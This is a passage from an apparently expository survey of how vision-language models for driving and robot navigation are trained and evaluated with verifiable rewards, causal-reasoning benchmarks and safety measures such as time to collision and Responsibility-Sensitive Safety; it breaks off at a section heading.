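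On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor spaces, a model with seven billion parameters scored 54.4% after training with right-or-wrong rewards and 60.0% with the full method. The smooth reward alone did not help (53.8%). Multiplying by the reward brought the score to 55.4%, and the rest of the gain came from tightening $k$ during training. When $k$ started at 5 instead of 1, the score was 54.5%, which supports the idea that near misses need credit early on. On questions about absolute distance, the full method raised the original model's score from 19.4% to 41.4%, which is still low.

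### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Computation can also supply the steps between a question and its answer. In *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning*, Pyo, Jung and colleagues (2026) generate simple scenes with exact geometry and express each question as a database query. One question asks which points lie within the polygon contained in polygon P2. The query first returns P1, the polygon inside P2, and then returns the points inside P1. A driving query might find every pedestrian within 20 metres, keep those on the left and then pick the nearest.

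Because each step returns an exact set of objects, a template can turn the steps into a correct reasoning trace. A language model then rewords the traces, but the researchers did not independently check that the rewording kept the meaning. They trained copies of a three-billion-parameter model on the same questions, some with the traces and some without. They then tested the copies on new scenes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

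| Training | All questions | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| Answers only | 59.9 | 80.6 | 44.7 |
| Traces with deliberate errors | 62.0 | 76.6 | 40.4 |
| Correct traces | 67.5 | 78.6 | 55.1 |
| Correct traces, then GRPO | 70.5 | 78.6 | 59.1 |

Correct traces made little difference on one-step questions but raised scores by ten points on five-step questions, where an early mistake makes every later step wrong. On the five-step questions, traces with errors were worse than no traces.

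The program guarantees the steps in the training examples, but it does not check the steps the trained model writes, because the GRPO stage rewards only the final answer and its format. The scenes are also much simpler than a street, with points, lines, polygons and plain solids. Even so, the training improved four models in 17 of 20 comparisons on outside benchmarks.

In *SCOUT*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test the model's own steps. Their model first lists the relevant objects, each with a box in the image and a depth, and then reasons from that list. They give the question and the trace, without the image, to the original, untrained model, and reward the trace only if that model can derive the correct answer. A trace such as "The pedestrian is at 13 metres and the van at 20, so the pedestrian is closer" would pass, while one that describes the street and then guesses should fail.

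When the researchers removed this reward's influence on training, a three-billion-parameter model's average score over six benchmarks fell from 67.9% to 65.2%. Its score on RoboSpatial, one of the harder benchmarks, fell from 72.8% to 67.5%.

The text-only test doesn't check whether the trace is true. A trace that put the pedestrian at 3 metres and the van at 90 would also pass. SCOUT has separate rewards for the boxes and depths for this reason, and it deducts 0.2 for each box beyond the number in the reference, because a model could otherwise earn reward by producing many boxes. However, another model estimated the reference depths from a single image. The trained models also got worse at numerical questions about video, where the larger one's score dropped from 40.5% to 29.4%.

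### Passing or failing in a 3D world

*VERIWORLD* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies computed checks to actions. The benchmark's 11 tasks, set in a 3D game engine, include finding a way through a maze, stacking objects and hitting a distant target. The agent receives feedback after each action, and a program uses the state of the world to decide whether the agent has reached the goal. For the mazes, a formal proof first establishes that the goal is reachable, so an agent can't fail because the maze is impossible.

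For many of the tasks, the researchers gave the agent either images, a text description of the relevant facts, or both, and left the task and the program unchanged. Some of the success rates were:

| Task | Model | Images | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a flat layout into a given shape | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Stack objects | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Hit a distant target | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
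| Shape a surface so that a ball lands on a target | GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Aim a ball on a curved surface | GPT-6.1 Sol | 28% | 28% | 11% |

The first four rows fit Han and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 could plan on a text map but struggled to recognise a turn from images. The images in these tasks came with some text, such as the positions of the objects to be stacked, so the gap does not measure vision alone. The extra facts made no difference in the last row, which is based on few runs.

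The program judges each run exactly, but the success rate depends on the controls as well as the model, which matters when applying the maze results to robot navigation. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 57% of 30 mazes when it chose one move at a time and 93% when it chose three to six at once, with the same total number of moves allowed. Across four models, the rate rose from 51% to 72%. In curved tunnels, single moves did better than batches, at 29% against 18%, and a third control method, in which the agent aims and then flies, reached 77%. The program also passes a run as soon as the goal condition holds. In a maze, that is closer to oracle success than to the stricter rule that a robot must decide to stop.

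### Correct options and missing evidence

A program that checks answers verifies only the parts of a response that it compares with the answer key. Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026) studied this limit in *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, using WaymoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about scenes filmed by eight cameras. They used GRPO to train Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. The reward was +2 for the correct option, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for a response with no readable option, plus small amounts for format. No part of the reward depended on which images supported the answer.

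The researchers tested the model on the same 5,519 questions, from 54 scenes, before and after training. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.4%, a gain of 1.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 2.41). Training corrected 215 wrong answers but made 124 correct answers wrong. For 213 of the 215 corrected answers, the original response already contained a readable but wrong option, so better formatting explains almost none of the improvement.

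The model chose the correct option more often after training, but the study doesn't show why. It may have become better at combining the camera views, or learned which kinds of option tend to be correct. The evaluation software could also replace a missing view with a black image without recording that it had done so, so the model may have answered some questions correctly without seeing the view it needed. Running a blind baseline before and after training would help to separate these explanations.

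The gains were also uneven. The trained model answered 41 more of 691 questions correctly in routine perception and prediction, but 12 fewer of 659 in safety-critical prediction, which includes whether a pedestrian will cross. Rickesh and colleagues conclude that equal rewards for all questions let the model improve on easy questions at the expense of rare hazards. Their counts support this only weakly, because safety-critical answers still improved overall. Across all five safety-critical categories, the model got 17 more of 1,958 questions right, a gain of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 on the remaining questions.

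Tan and colleagues observed the loss of visual evidence more directly. Their model marks points in the image as it reasons, and a verifier checks whether each point falls on the object named in the reasoning trace. When they rewarded only the final answer, the points rapidly became less accurate during training.

### Where computation runs out

Testing those points requires each object's outline, which ordinary images don't include. Tan and colleagues therefore use one model to detect the named object and another to trace its edge. The last step is still a computation, but if the detector mistakes a postbox for a pedestrian, the program will reward a driving model for making the same mistake. Any scene without measured geometry has this problem, including most dashcam footage. A navigation simulator stores the position of every wall and chair, but a robot in a real home has no such record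 unless someone scans the rooms, and the scan becomes outdated if the chairs are moved.

Labelled recordings are also incomplete. The questions in *GeoVLDrive* come from annotations of vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles, cones, barriers and other static objects. If nobody has labelled a mattress in the road, the program can't generate a question about it, and a check for invented objects would count a correct mention of it as an error.

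Free-text answers are the hardest to score. *nuReasoning* reports word overlap between an explanation and a reference only as a secondary measure, and bases its main conclusions on choices, numbers, coordinates and trajectories. Tan and colleagues use a language model to score free-text answers. A program could check "the pedestrian is 13 metres away on the left" once someone had extracted the numbers from the trace. But "the pedestrian could step out, so slow slightly" contains a forecast and a reason, and a program can't check either from the coordinates of the present scene.

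## Causal reasoning: what made the vehicle act and what would have changed it

To test whether the pedestrian caused the car to slow, as "the pedestrian could step out, so slow slightly" implies, we need to know what the car would have done without the pedestrian. The recording doesn't show this because it only covers the drive with the pedestrian present.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause into three levels. Data that answer questions at one level are generally not enough for the next. At the junction, where the car continues through a green light, the three levels look like this:

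| Level | Question | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do cars continue when the light is green? | $P(\text{continue} \mid \text{green})$ |
| Intervention | If someone switched the light to red now, would the car continue? | $P(\text{continue} \mid do(\text{red}))$ |
| Counterfactual | The light was green and the car continued. Would it have continued had the light been red? | $P(\text{continue}_{\text{red}} \mid \text{green, continued})$ |

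The term $do(\text{red})$ means that someone sets the light to red, regardless of what normally controls it. Pedestrians usually wait at the kerb while cars have a green light, so seeing a pedestrian wait is evidence that cars will continue. But asking a pedestrian to wait at the kerb would not make a car drive through a red light. A model that learned only from recordings could mistake this correlation for a cause.

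Answering a counterfactual question also requires knowing what happened on that occasion. Suppose the car crossed the stop line at 40 km/h. If the light had turned red one second before the car reached the line, the car almost certainly could not have stopped in time. It was 11 metres away, and hard braking from 40 km/h takes about ten metres, not counting the distance travelled during the reaction time. At a lower speed, it might have stopped.

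In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) turned Pearl's levels into a benchmark for driving models. They add a preliminary level, causal discovery, which involves identifying which objects are causes at all. They classify a question as counterfactual only if the answer depends on both what the car did and details of the particular scene. The red-light question in the table resembles an example from their introduction, but it would fail this test because "cars stop at red lights" answers it at any junction.

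### Active, dormant and distractor objects

The benchmark divides visible objects into three classes. Chembu and colleagues write the definitions for each link between an object and the car. For an object $X$ with a single link, they come to:

$$\text{active}(X) \iff S(G) \neq S(G^{-X})$$

$$\text{dormant}(X) \iff \neg\,\text{active}(X) \;\wedge\; \exists\, x' \in R_\delta(X) : \text{active}(X \mapsto x')$$

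$$\text{distractor}(X) \iff \neg\,\text{active}(X) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{dormant}(X)$$

Here $S$ is the car's present state (its speed, acceleration and change of heading), $G$ is the scene over the past two seconds, and $G^{-X}$ is the same scene with $X$ absent throughout. $R_\delta(X)$ is the set of states that $X$ could reach by its own action within $\delta$ = 0.5 seconds. An object is active if removing it would change what the car is doing, dormant if one realistic move would make it active, and a distractor otherwise.

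In Chembu and colleagues' example, the green light is active, the pedestrian by the crosswalk is dormant and the parked vehicle is a distractor. But small changes to the scene change the objects' classes.

| Object | Situation | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Green light | The car continues because of it | Active |
| Pedestrian | Moving towards the road, but the car has not responded | Dormant |
| Pedestrian | Standing still and facing away, and the car has not responded | Distractor |
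| Pedestrian | The car slows slightly because of them | Active |
| Parked vehicle | Clear of the lane, and the car holds its course | Distractor |
| Parked vehicle | The car keeps half a metre further left to pass it | Active |

At our junction the car slows slightly. If it slows because of the pedestrian, the pedestrian is active. If it slows for some other reason, the pedestrian is dormant or a distractor. Annotators must therefore decide why the car slowed before they can assign the class. They can't rerun the drive without the pedestrian, so they look for signs of a response in the car's speed, lane position and route.

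These signs concern the recorded car, which a person was driving. A model could explain that person's behaviour correctly and still brake for a different reason when it drives.

A "distractor" is irrelevant to what the car is doing now, but it may still be a hazard. The rules exclude events such as a parked car's door opening, and people who show no sign of moving. Chembu and colleagues accept this loss of coverage because otherwise almost every nearby person or vehicle would count as dormant. But in half a second, a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres while a person on foot covers less than one. A careful driver looks more than half a second ahead and leaves room for a door to open.

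### Two causes of one stop

Now suppose the car brakes when the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. It would still brake if either the red light or the pedestrian were removed, so under the formula neither is active, although each is enough to stop the car. Any test that removes one thing at a time has this weakness.

Chembu and colleagues handle this with a rule outside the formula that counts both objects as active if each independently constrains the car. They then ask separately whether each cause was sufficient (would it have stopped the car alone?) and whether it was necessary (would the car have kept going without it?). Here each cause is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

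The answer changes if the second cause is a car ahead that is waiting at the same light.

| Change | Red light and crossing pedestrian | Red light and waiting car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The light turns green | The car still stops, for the pedestrian | Both cars go |
| The other cause disappears | The car still stops, for the light | The car still stops, for the light |

The light controls the car ahead, so a change to the light affects both causes. The benchmark's rules carry each change forward to everything that depends on it. Chembu and colleagues estimate that ignoring such overlaps would give the wrong answer about half the time in scenes like the second one.

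One type of question tests a related inference, that learning of one cause makes another less necessary as an explanation. The best models overall did badly on it. Cosmos-Reason-2, the overall leader, got 29% right, while SimLingo, second from last overall, got 72%. Chembu and colleagues attribute this to some weak models' habit of answering "no", which is often the correct answer. A high score on these questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can reason about two causes.

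### How the questions and paths were made

The benchmark starts from about four moments in each of 850 nuScenes recordings. The researchers dropped moments with no road users nearby or no visible reason for the car's behaviour, which left 3,189. For each one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a causal graph from camera images, overhead maps and the movements of nearby road users. Arrows in the graph run from each cause to what it affects, for example from a traffic light to the car ahead, and from that car to the ego vehicle.

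Human reviewers checked every graph and corrected 46% of them. Most corrections changed an object's class, usually from cause to distractor. Reviewers made that change to 1,739 objects and the reverse change to only 314. Chembu and colleagues take this as evidence that leading models do not yet identify causes reliably, though they say imperfect prompts may also have contributed to the errors.

They then selected 815 moments, favouring the rarer causal structures, and used language models and fixed rules to turn the graphs into 7,285 questions. Nearly half of the questions are about distractors, a third about active objects and a fifth about dormant ones. Random guessing would score 45.8%, because 83% of the questions are yes-no and the rest have four options.

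To check the answers, an annotator who had not reviewed the underlying graphs answered 365 of the questions without seeing the official answers. The annotator's answers differed from the official ones in three cases, an error rate of 0.82% (95% confidence interval 0.28% to 2.39%).

Agreement was lower in another check, in which two people independently classified the objects in 50 moments. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.91 for distractors and 0.87 for active objects, but 0.63 for dormant ones, where people have to guess what a pedestrian intends. The answers about dormant objects are therefore probably more open to dispute than the overall error rate suggests. However, a question can be clearer than the classification it is based on, because it states its premise.

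For some questions, the researchers also built the path the car should take under the changed premise. Claude Opus 4.6 placed the changed objects in the scene and chose the car's positions half a second apart. A program rejected positions that caused a collision, left the lane or required an impossible movement. A final audit removed 177 of the 1,177 paths. Of the 1,000 left, 209 follow an intervention and start from the present, while 791 follow a counterfactual and start 1.5 seconds in the past.

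### Thirteen models

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving VLAs and three general VLMs. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model that NVIDIA trained for physical reasoning, had the highest accuracy, at 70.6%. The driving model ImpromptuVLA scored 69.3%. The average was 52.5%, and four of the driving models scored below chance.

A score below chance may reflect the format of a model's answers as much as their content. The scoring program looked for "yes", "no" or an option letter, and it counted any response without one as wrong. The researchers believe this is why Orion, a driving model, scored zero on multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 57.3% overall but 68.7% on yes-no questions, where it ranked fourth.

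Correct answers also came with poor explanations. Two judges rated the models' written reasons from 0 to 2 on four criteria, and Orion's averaged 0.19. All 13 models did worst on recognising that an object's influence depends on conditions, where they averaged 0.54.

To estimate the effect of driving-specific training, Chembu and colleagues compared four of the driving models with the general models they were built from.

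| General model | Accuracy | Driving model | Accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | OpenREAD | 63.8% | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | −11.2 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 62.9% | RecogDrive | 54.3% | −8.7 |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | −33.7 |

OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA started from the same model, so the nine-point gap between them comes from what their developers did afterwards. The comparison for RecogDrive is less exact because its developers started from InternVL3, while the table lists a later version.

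Chembu and colleagues suspect that reward design explains the differences, since the largest loss occurred in Alpamayo-1.5, whose training rewarded agreement between its reasoning and its path. They acknowledge that this explanation rests on three models, none of which they retrained. Later training on writing short traces and paths may also have made the models worse at answering questions of any kind, so the losses may not be specific to causal reasoning. A set of non-causal questions in the same format would help to show whether this happened.

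On average, the driving models were 6.8 points more accurate on active objects than on distractors, while the general models were 6.5 points more accurate on distractors. Chembu and colleagues conclude that driving training makes models treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as causes. However, the correct answer to many distractor questions is "no", so a tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern. The researchers paired some distractor questions with similarly worded ones about active objects, where the answer is "yes", but allowed at most two such pairs per scene.

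All 13 models have roughly 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The scores are still relevant to cars, because a model that has to run on board is usually small. The corrections to Claude Opus 4.6's graphs are the closest the study comes to testing a much more capable model.

### Driving under a changed premise

A model's correct answer about a pedestrian stepping out is of little use if its planned path doesn't account for the pedestrian. Chembu and colleagues therefore gave the models the original images and a written premise, such as a person stepping onto the crosswalk, and asked for both an answer and a path. The table compares the planned paths' average distance from the reference path in the recorded scene and under an intervention. The last column covers interventions and counterfactuals together.

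| Model | Questions correct | Error in the recorded scene | Error under an intervention | Paths that barely changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m | 42% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m | 34% |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | 3.68 m | 5.76 m | 24% |
| Orion | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m | 99% |

UniDrive-VLA was the most accurate planner in the recorded scenes, but its error quadrupled when the premise changed. Orion planned almost the same path regardless of the premise. WiseAD responded best to the changes. 49% of its paths changed meaningfully in the right direction, compared with 20% for the next-best model, but it answered fewer questions correctly than it would have by guessing.

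Averaged over 13 models, the error was 3.70 metres in the recorded scenes, 4.46 metres under interventions and 3.09 metres under counterfactuals. Counterfactual paths cover a shorter time, so predictions have less time to drift from the reference. Several models also defaulted to short, generic paths, such as slowing to a stop, which happened to be close to many of the references. The lower error therefore doesn't show that counterfactuals are easier. Chembu and colleagues describe the counterfactual part as a stress test in an unfamiliar format.

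The reference paths are constructed, and each, like a single human path, may show only one of several safe responses. Chembu and colleagues reply that every such test on recorded drives has this limit, because no recording could contain the real alternative. They describe their paths as physically and causally consistent references, not as ground truth.

A more serious objection is that the text puts a person on the crosswalk while the cameras show an empty one. A planner that gives more weight to camera images than to text will do badly here, but might still brake promptly for a real pedestrian. Chembu and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and think it is why the paths stay close to the original. The test therefore measures whether language can steer the planner. Testing whether the planner responds to pedestrians would require images that show one.

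The researchers also conclude that how well a model answers causal questions is statistically unrelated to how well it drives. Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and path error in the recorded scenes was −0.1, where a negative value means that models with better answers tend to drive more accurately. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.62 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with no relationship, a fairly strong one in the expected direction, or a moderate one in the opposite direction.

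Path error also depends on how a model produces its path. Chembu and colleagues found that models with a dedicated component for waypoints were far more accurate than those that wrote coordinates as text. This difference could hide a link between reasoning and driving when models are compared, so it would be more informative to check whether each model drives worse in the scenes it explains wrongly.

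### Replacing the reasoning text

Chembu and colleagues also intervened on the reasoning trace. They used one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light at an open junction. They replaced the model's trace with each of five others, which were a warning that a pedestrian was approaching the crosswalk, a statement that the light had turned red and the car must brake at once, and three separate calls to accelerate hard, turn left and turn right. If the path depended on the text, the five paths should have differed clearly.

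They tried this on two driving models, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, and two general ones, Cosmos-Reason-2 and a version of Qwen3-VL-8B. As long as the models had the camera images, the replaced text had no visible effect on any of the four. When the researchers hid the images, OpenREAD's paths began to spread out, and they spread further when the researchers also removed the record of the car's recent motion. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed together in every condition.

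Removing the trace altogether had more mixed effects. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change, and OpenREAD's changed slightly. The two general models produced unusable paths, even though they still had the images and the motion record. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text was not essential to the path in any of the four models, but the general models' unusable paths don't fit that conclusion. Those models may need some text to be present, whatever it says, or removing it may have disrupted them in some other way.

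Text that calls for emergency braking at a red light is also false in this scene, where the light is green, so a planner that ignored it acted more safely. A stronger test would use many more scenes and include true statements about something the planner had missed. Chembu and colleagues call the result an existence proof, showing that a model can write a reasoning trace that does not affect its path. Tang and colleagues warn of the same risk where a separate planner or action component produces the path. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) provides broader evidence of a related gap, finding that current models often state one action and execute another.

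### Judging actions the driver did not take

Another way to test causal knowledge is to keep the scene the same and change the car's action. *OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) grouped the paths in nuScenes into common manoeuvres, such as stopping, turning left and accelerating, and simulated these manoeuvres in each scene. A program checked whether the car would hit something, leave the road or run a red light. GPT-4 assessed the traffic rules that the labels did not cover and then wrote questions, such as what might happen if the car accelerated and turned left.

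In Pearl's terms, these are mostly interventions, since the question looks forward from the present and does not depend on what the driver went on to do. The researchers compared the outcomes that a model predicted with those from the simulation. Their better model scored as follows:

| Outcome | Share of the model's predictions that were correct | Share of actual cases that it identified |
|---|---|---|
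| Collision | 34% | 71% |
| Leaving the drivable area | 49% | 59% |
| Running a red light | 59% | 63% |
| Safe | 72% | 58% |

About two in three of its collision warnings were false, and it still missed 29% of the collisions. The simulation also has errors because other road users do not react to the simulated car. If the simulated car brakes, for example, the car behind may continue as recorded and hit it, though a real driver would probably have slowed down.

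Training on these questions reduced the collision rate of the model's planned paths from 3.2% to 1.9% when it had no information about the car's own motion. But the training did not carry over to the questions from Chembu and colleagues, where an OmniDrive model came last with 24.1%. That model uses an older base model than most of the others, and its training covered the effects of the car's manoeuvres rather than the reasons for them.

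The 20,000 clips in *nuReasoning* also have labels for actions the driver did not take. An alternative is "safe" if it raises no safety or legal concern, "suboptimal" if it needlessly gives up some safety margin, comfort or progress, and "unsafe" if it creates a concrete risk, such as a collision. Holding speed behind a slowing car is suboptimal in one example, and moving right into a stationary truck and construction barrels is unsafe. Nobody carried out the alternatives, so the labels are judgements made under a guideline. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted them, and experts initially agreed with 76% of the drafts, compared with 85% of its explanations of the action the driver took. The experts corrected errors and dropped cases that stayed ambiguous.

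Models not trained on the dataset answered 38% to 56% of the counterfactual questions correctly, while those trained on it answered 82% to 83%. Part of that gain may come from learning the guideline's boundary between suboptimal and unsafe. *nuReasoning* cautions that a high score shows agreement with checked explanations, not that the model has recovered the causes of a decision.

The way the explanations were written justifies that caution. Gemini had access to the path that the car went on to take, and was instructed to resolve any conflicting evidence in favour of that path. If a driver went through a light that looked red, the draft would treat the light as permitting it, and a human reviewer would have to catch the mistake. The instructions also asked for the single most restrictive factor, with collisions ranked above traffic rules. When a red light and a crossing pedestrian each require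 a stop, the explanation would therefore centre on the pedestrian. A model that cited the light would be just as right about the cause, but its answer would not match the explanation.

Labels of this kind can still improve driving. The researchers trained versions of a small VLA on the same clips and gave each a planning score out of 100, which combines safety, progress, comfort and closeness to the human path. Over three training runs, the score averaged 64.5 with no reasoning labels, 71.5 with explanations of the chosen action, and 72.3 when the labels also covered the alternatives. The benefit did not depend on a reasoning trace, since these versions wrote no text while driving. A version that wrote a trace before planning took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2 and scored no better.

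### Causes in robot navigation

The usual navigation scores record where a robot stops and how far it has travelled, but not why it took a particular turn. *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasons, using 1,112 questions about robots across ten kinds of task, including navigating among people and assessing risk. A judge compares a model's written steps with a reference and separately scores physical causality, which covers how objects, movements and forces affect one another.

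One question is what a robot on grassy ground should consider in order to move stably, and the reference answer mentions that its wheels may slip. This tests for the knowledge that grass can cause slipping. Testing whether the grass made a particular robot slow down would require a second run on firm ground.

The three classes of object used for driving could also apply inside a building. Suppose a robot looking for the kitchen turns left through an open door. It passes a chair against the wall, and further along the corridor a person is starting to walk towards its path. The door is active, because the robot would have gone another way had it been closed. The person is dormant and the chair is a distractor. But the robot turned mainly because it guessed that the kitchen lay beyond the door. A test can't remove a guess from the scene as it could an object, so it would have to change the evidence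 for the guess, such as a dining table visible through the doorway.

In a simulator, unlike in a road recording, researchers can delete the table, return the robot to the same spot with the same history and let the model choose again, several times if its choices vary. Comparing only the next decision makes sense because one different turn can change the whole route. If the robot still turns left, the table was not necessary, but it may have been one of two sufficient clues, with a refrigerator beside it as the other. To check, the researchers would need to delete the refrigerator alone, and then both objects together.

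## Safety-aware decisions: rules, exceptions and acceptable risk

If the pedestrian at the junction never steps off the kerb, the car passes without incident whether or not it slowed down, so the outcome can't show which choice was safer. A decision is safety-aware if the model chooses an action because of the hazards present and possible, and the action allows for what might happen.

### One outcome, two choices

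In this example, two cars approach the crosswalk at 50 km/h. One holds its speed and the other slows to 40 km/h. Both take half a second to react and can then brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The table shows what would happen if the pedestrian stepped out when each car was 15 metres away.

| | Holds 50 km/h | Slows to 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian stays on the kerb | No harm | No harm |
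| Distance needed to stop | 19.0 m | 13.3 m |
| The pedestrian steps out | Reaches the crosswalk at 29 km/h | Stops 1.7 m short |

If the pedestrian stays put, the recording contains only the first row. The second row can still be computed from the recording, because it depends on the car's speed and brakes, not on what the pedestrian did.

Even the slower car may not have made a safety-aware decision. It may slow at every crosswalk, even an empty one, or it may have slowed for a bump in the road. Testing this requires rerunning the scene without the pedestrian, as in the causal tests above.

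A car can obey the traffic rules and still be unsafe. If two cars both have a green light and are within the speed limit, a check of the rules would pass them both, even if they are about to collide. Caution can also create danger. Stopping in a motorway lane is the most cautious action for a car whose model cannot tell what lies ahead, but a car behind it travelling at 108 km/h may need about 135 metres to stop if it brakes at only 4 m/s².

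Accident counts can separate good choices from lucky ones only over enormous distances. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimated that human driving leads to about one fatal accident per million hours. A system with the same rate has a 37% chance of driving a million hours without a fatal accident. They estimated that a system would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it is a thousand times safer than human drivers, and would have to start again after any change to its planning software.

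### Time to collision

Researchers therefore also measure how close a situation came to harm. The most widely used measure is time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to work by Hayward in 1972. For one car following another, it is the gap $d$ divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

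$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_r - v_f} \;\text{ if } v_r > v_f, \qquad \text{TTC} = \infty \;\text{ otherwise}$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. If the rear car travels at 15 m/s, the front car travels at 10 m/s and the gap is 20 metres, they will collide in four seconds unless one of them changes speed.

Time to collision means little without a threshold. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of driving scenarios generated by a language model, classes anything under 0.5 seconds as unsafe and anything else under one second as a near miss. These thresholds can class a car as safe when it can no longer avoid a crash by braking. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 16 metres away has a time to collision of 1.07 seconds, which falls in the safe class. With a half-second reaction and braking at 8 m/s², it needs 21.6 metres to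 stop. A related measure, time to brake, gives the time left before braking would be too late. Here it is 0.13 seconds, which is shorter than the car's reaction time.

Time to collision also misses hazards that have not yet begun to move. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, defines it for any two road users as the shortest time until their predicted paths meet, or infinity if they never do. The pedestrian on the kerb is standing still, so their predicted path never meets either car's, and the time to collision is infinite for both cars in the table. According to the review, the measure is also much less valid at intersections than when one car follows another.

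One remedy is the worst time to collision, which is the shortest time to collision across all the paths that each road user could take. For the pedestrian, it would be around a second. But it also flags almost everyone on a busy pavement, since nearly all of them could step into the road. The measure will catch every critical situation but raise many false alarms, which are acceptable for searching recordings but not for deciding when to brake.

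### A safe following distance

When one car follows another at the same speed, their time to collision is infinite even if they are five metres apart. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a stricter measure in their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model. It is the gap the rear car needs to avoid a collision if the front car suddenly brakes hard.

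The calculation assumes that the rear car takes a time $\rho$ to react and may even accelerate at up to $a$ during that time. It then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The smallest safe gap is:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. In the following example, both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s².

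| Part | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car while reacting | 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 7.75 m |
| Rear car while braking, now from 16 m/s | 16² / (2 × 4) | 32.00 m |
| Front car while braking | 15² / (2 × 8) | −14.06 m |
| **Smallest safe gap** | | **25.7 m** |

With a gap of only five metres, these assumptions would lead to a collision about 1.1 seconds after the front car began to brake.

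The rear car isn't necessarily at fault when the gap is below the minimum, since another car may have just cut in. RSS defines any such gap as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response": accelerate no faster than $a$ during the reaction time, then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always responds this way will never hit the car ahead, provided the car ahead does not brake harder than $b_{\max}$ or roll backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied formal verification to the model, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars driving towards each other.

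The proof covers the choice of action but not the perception behind it. If the model estimates that the car in front is 30 metres away when it is 20, the formula will classify an unsafe gap as safe. The spatial errors described in the earlier sections therefore also affect the safety check.

### Acceptable risk and responsibility

The 25.7-metre gap depends heavily on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If it could brake at no more than 4 m/s², the safe gap would shrink to 11.6 metres. If it could stop instantly, as in a crash with something solid, the gap would have to be 39.8 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that assuming an instant stop means treating every car ahead as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the assumed values, because these determine which mistakes by other people a driver has to allow for.

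That is a decision about acceptable risk, and no calculation can settle it. The researchers use the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway to show that absolute safety is unattainable. Other cars surround it, and nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it. It could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. The researchers therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and that makes up for reasonable mistakes by others.

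The example of the pedestrian at the junction shows how this aim differs from minimising risk. The researchers describe almost the same scene, in which a pedestrian stands on the pavement facing a red light at a crossing while a car approaches on green. The car has priority, so under RSS it may assume that the pedestrian will stay put and may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, the car must brake, but it is not responsible for the collision if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop.

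By this standard, the car that held 50 km/h did nothing wrong. It had no duty to slow to 40 km/h, although doing so would have avoided the collision in the table. A verifier based on responsibility would pass both cars, while one based on expected harm would rank the slower one higher. Neither verdict is a mistake, so a benchmark has to state which standard it uses for its safety score to be interpretable.

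RSS requires more than obeying signals. One of its principles is that right of way is given, not taken. If another car has run a red light and is stuck in the junction, a driver with a green light and enough room to stop must still brake. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, the car must also allow for a standing person moving in any direction. A person who accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate could cover 50 centimetres, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around them.

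### One score from many rules

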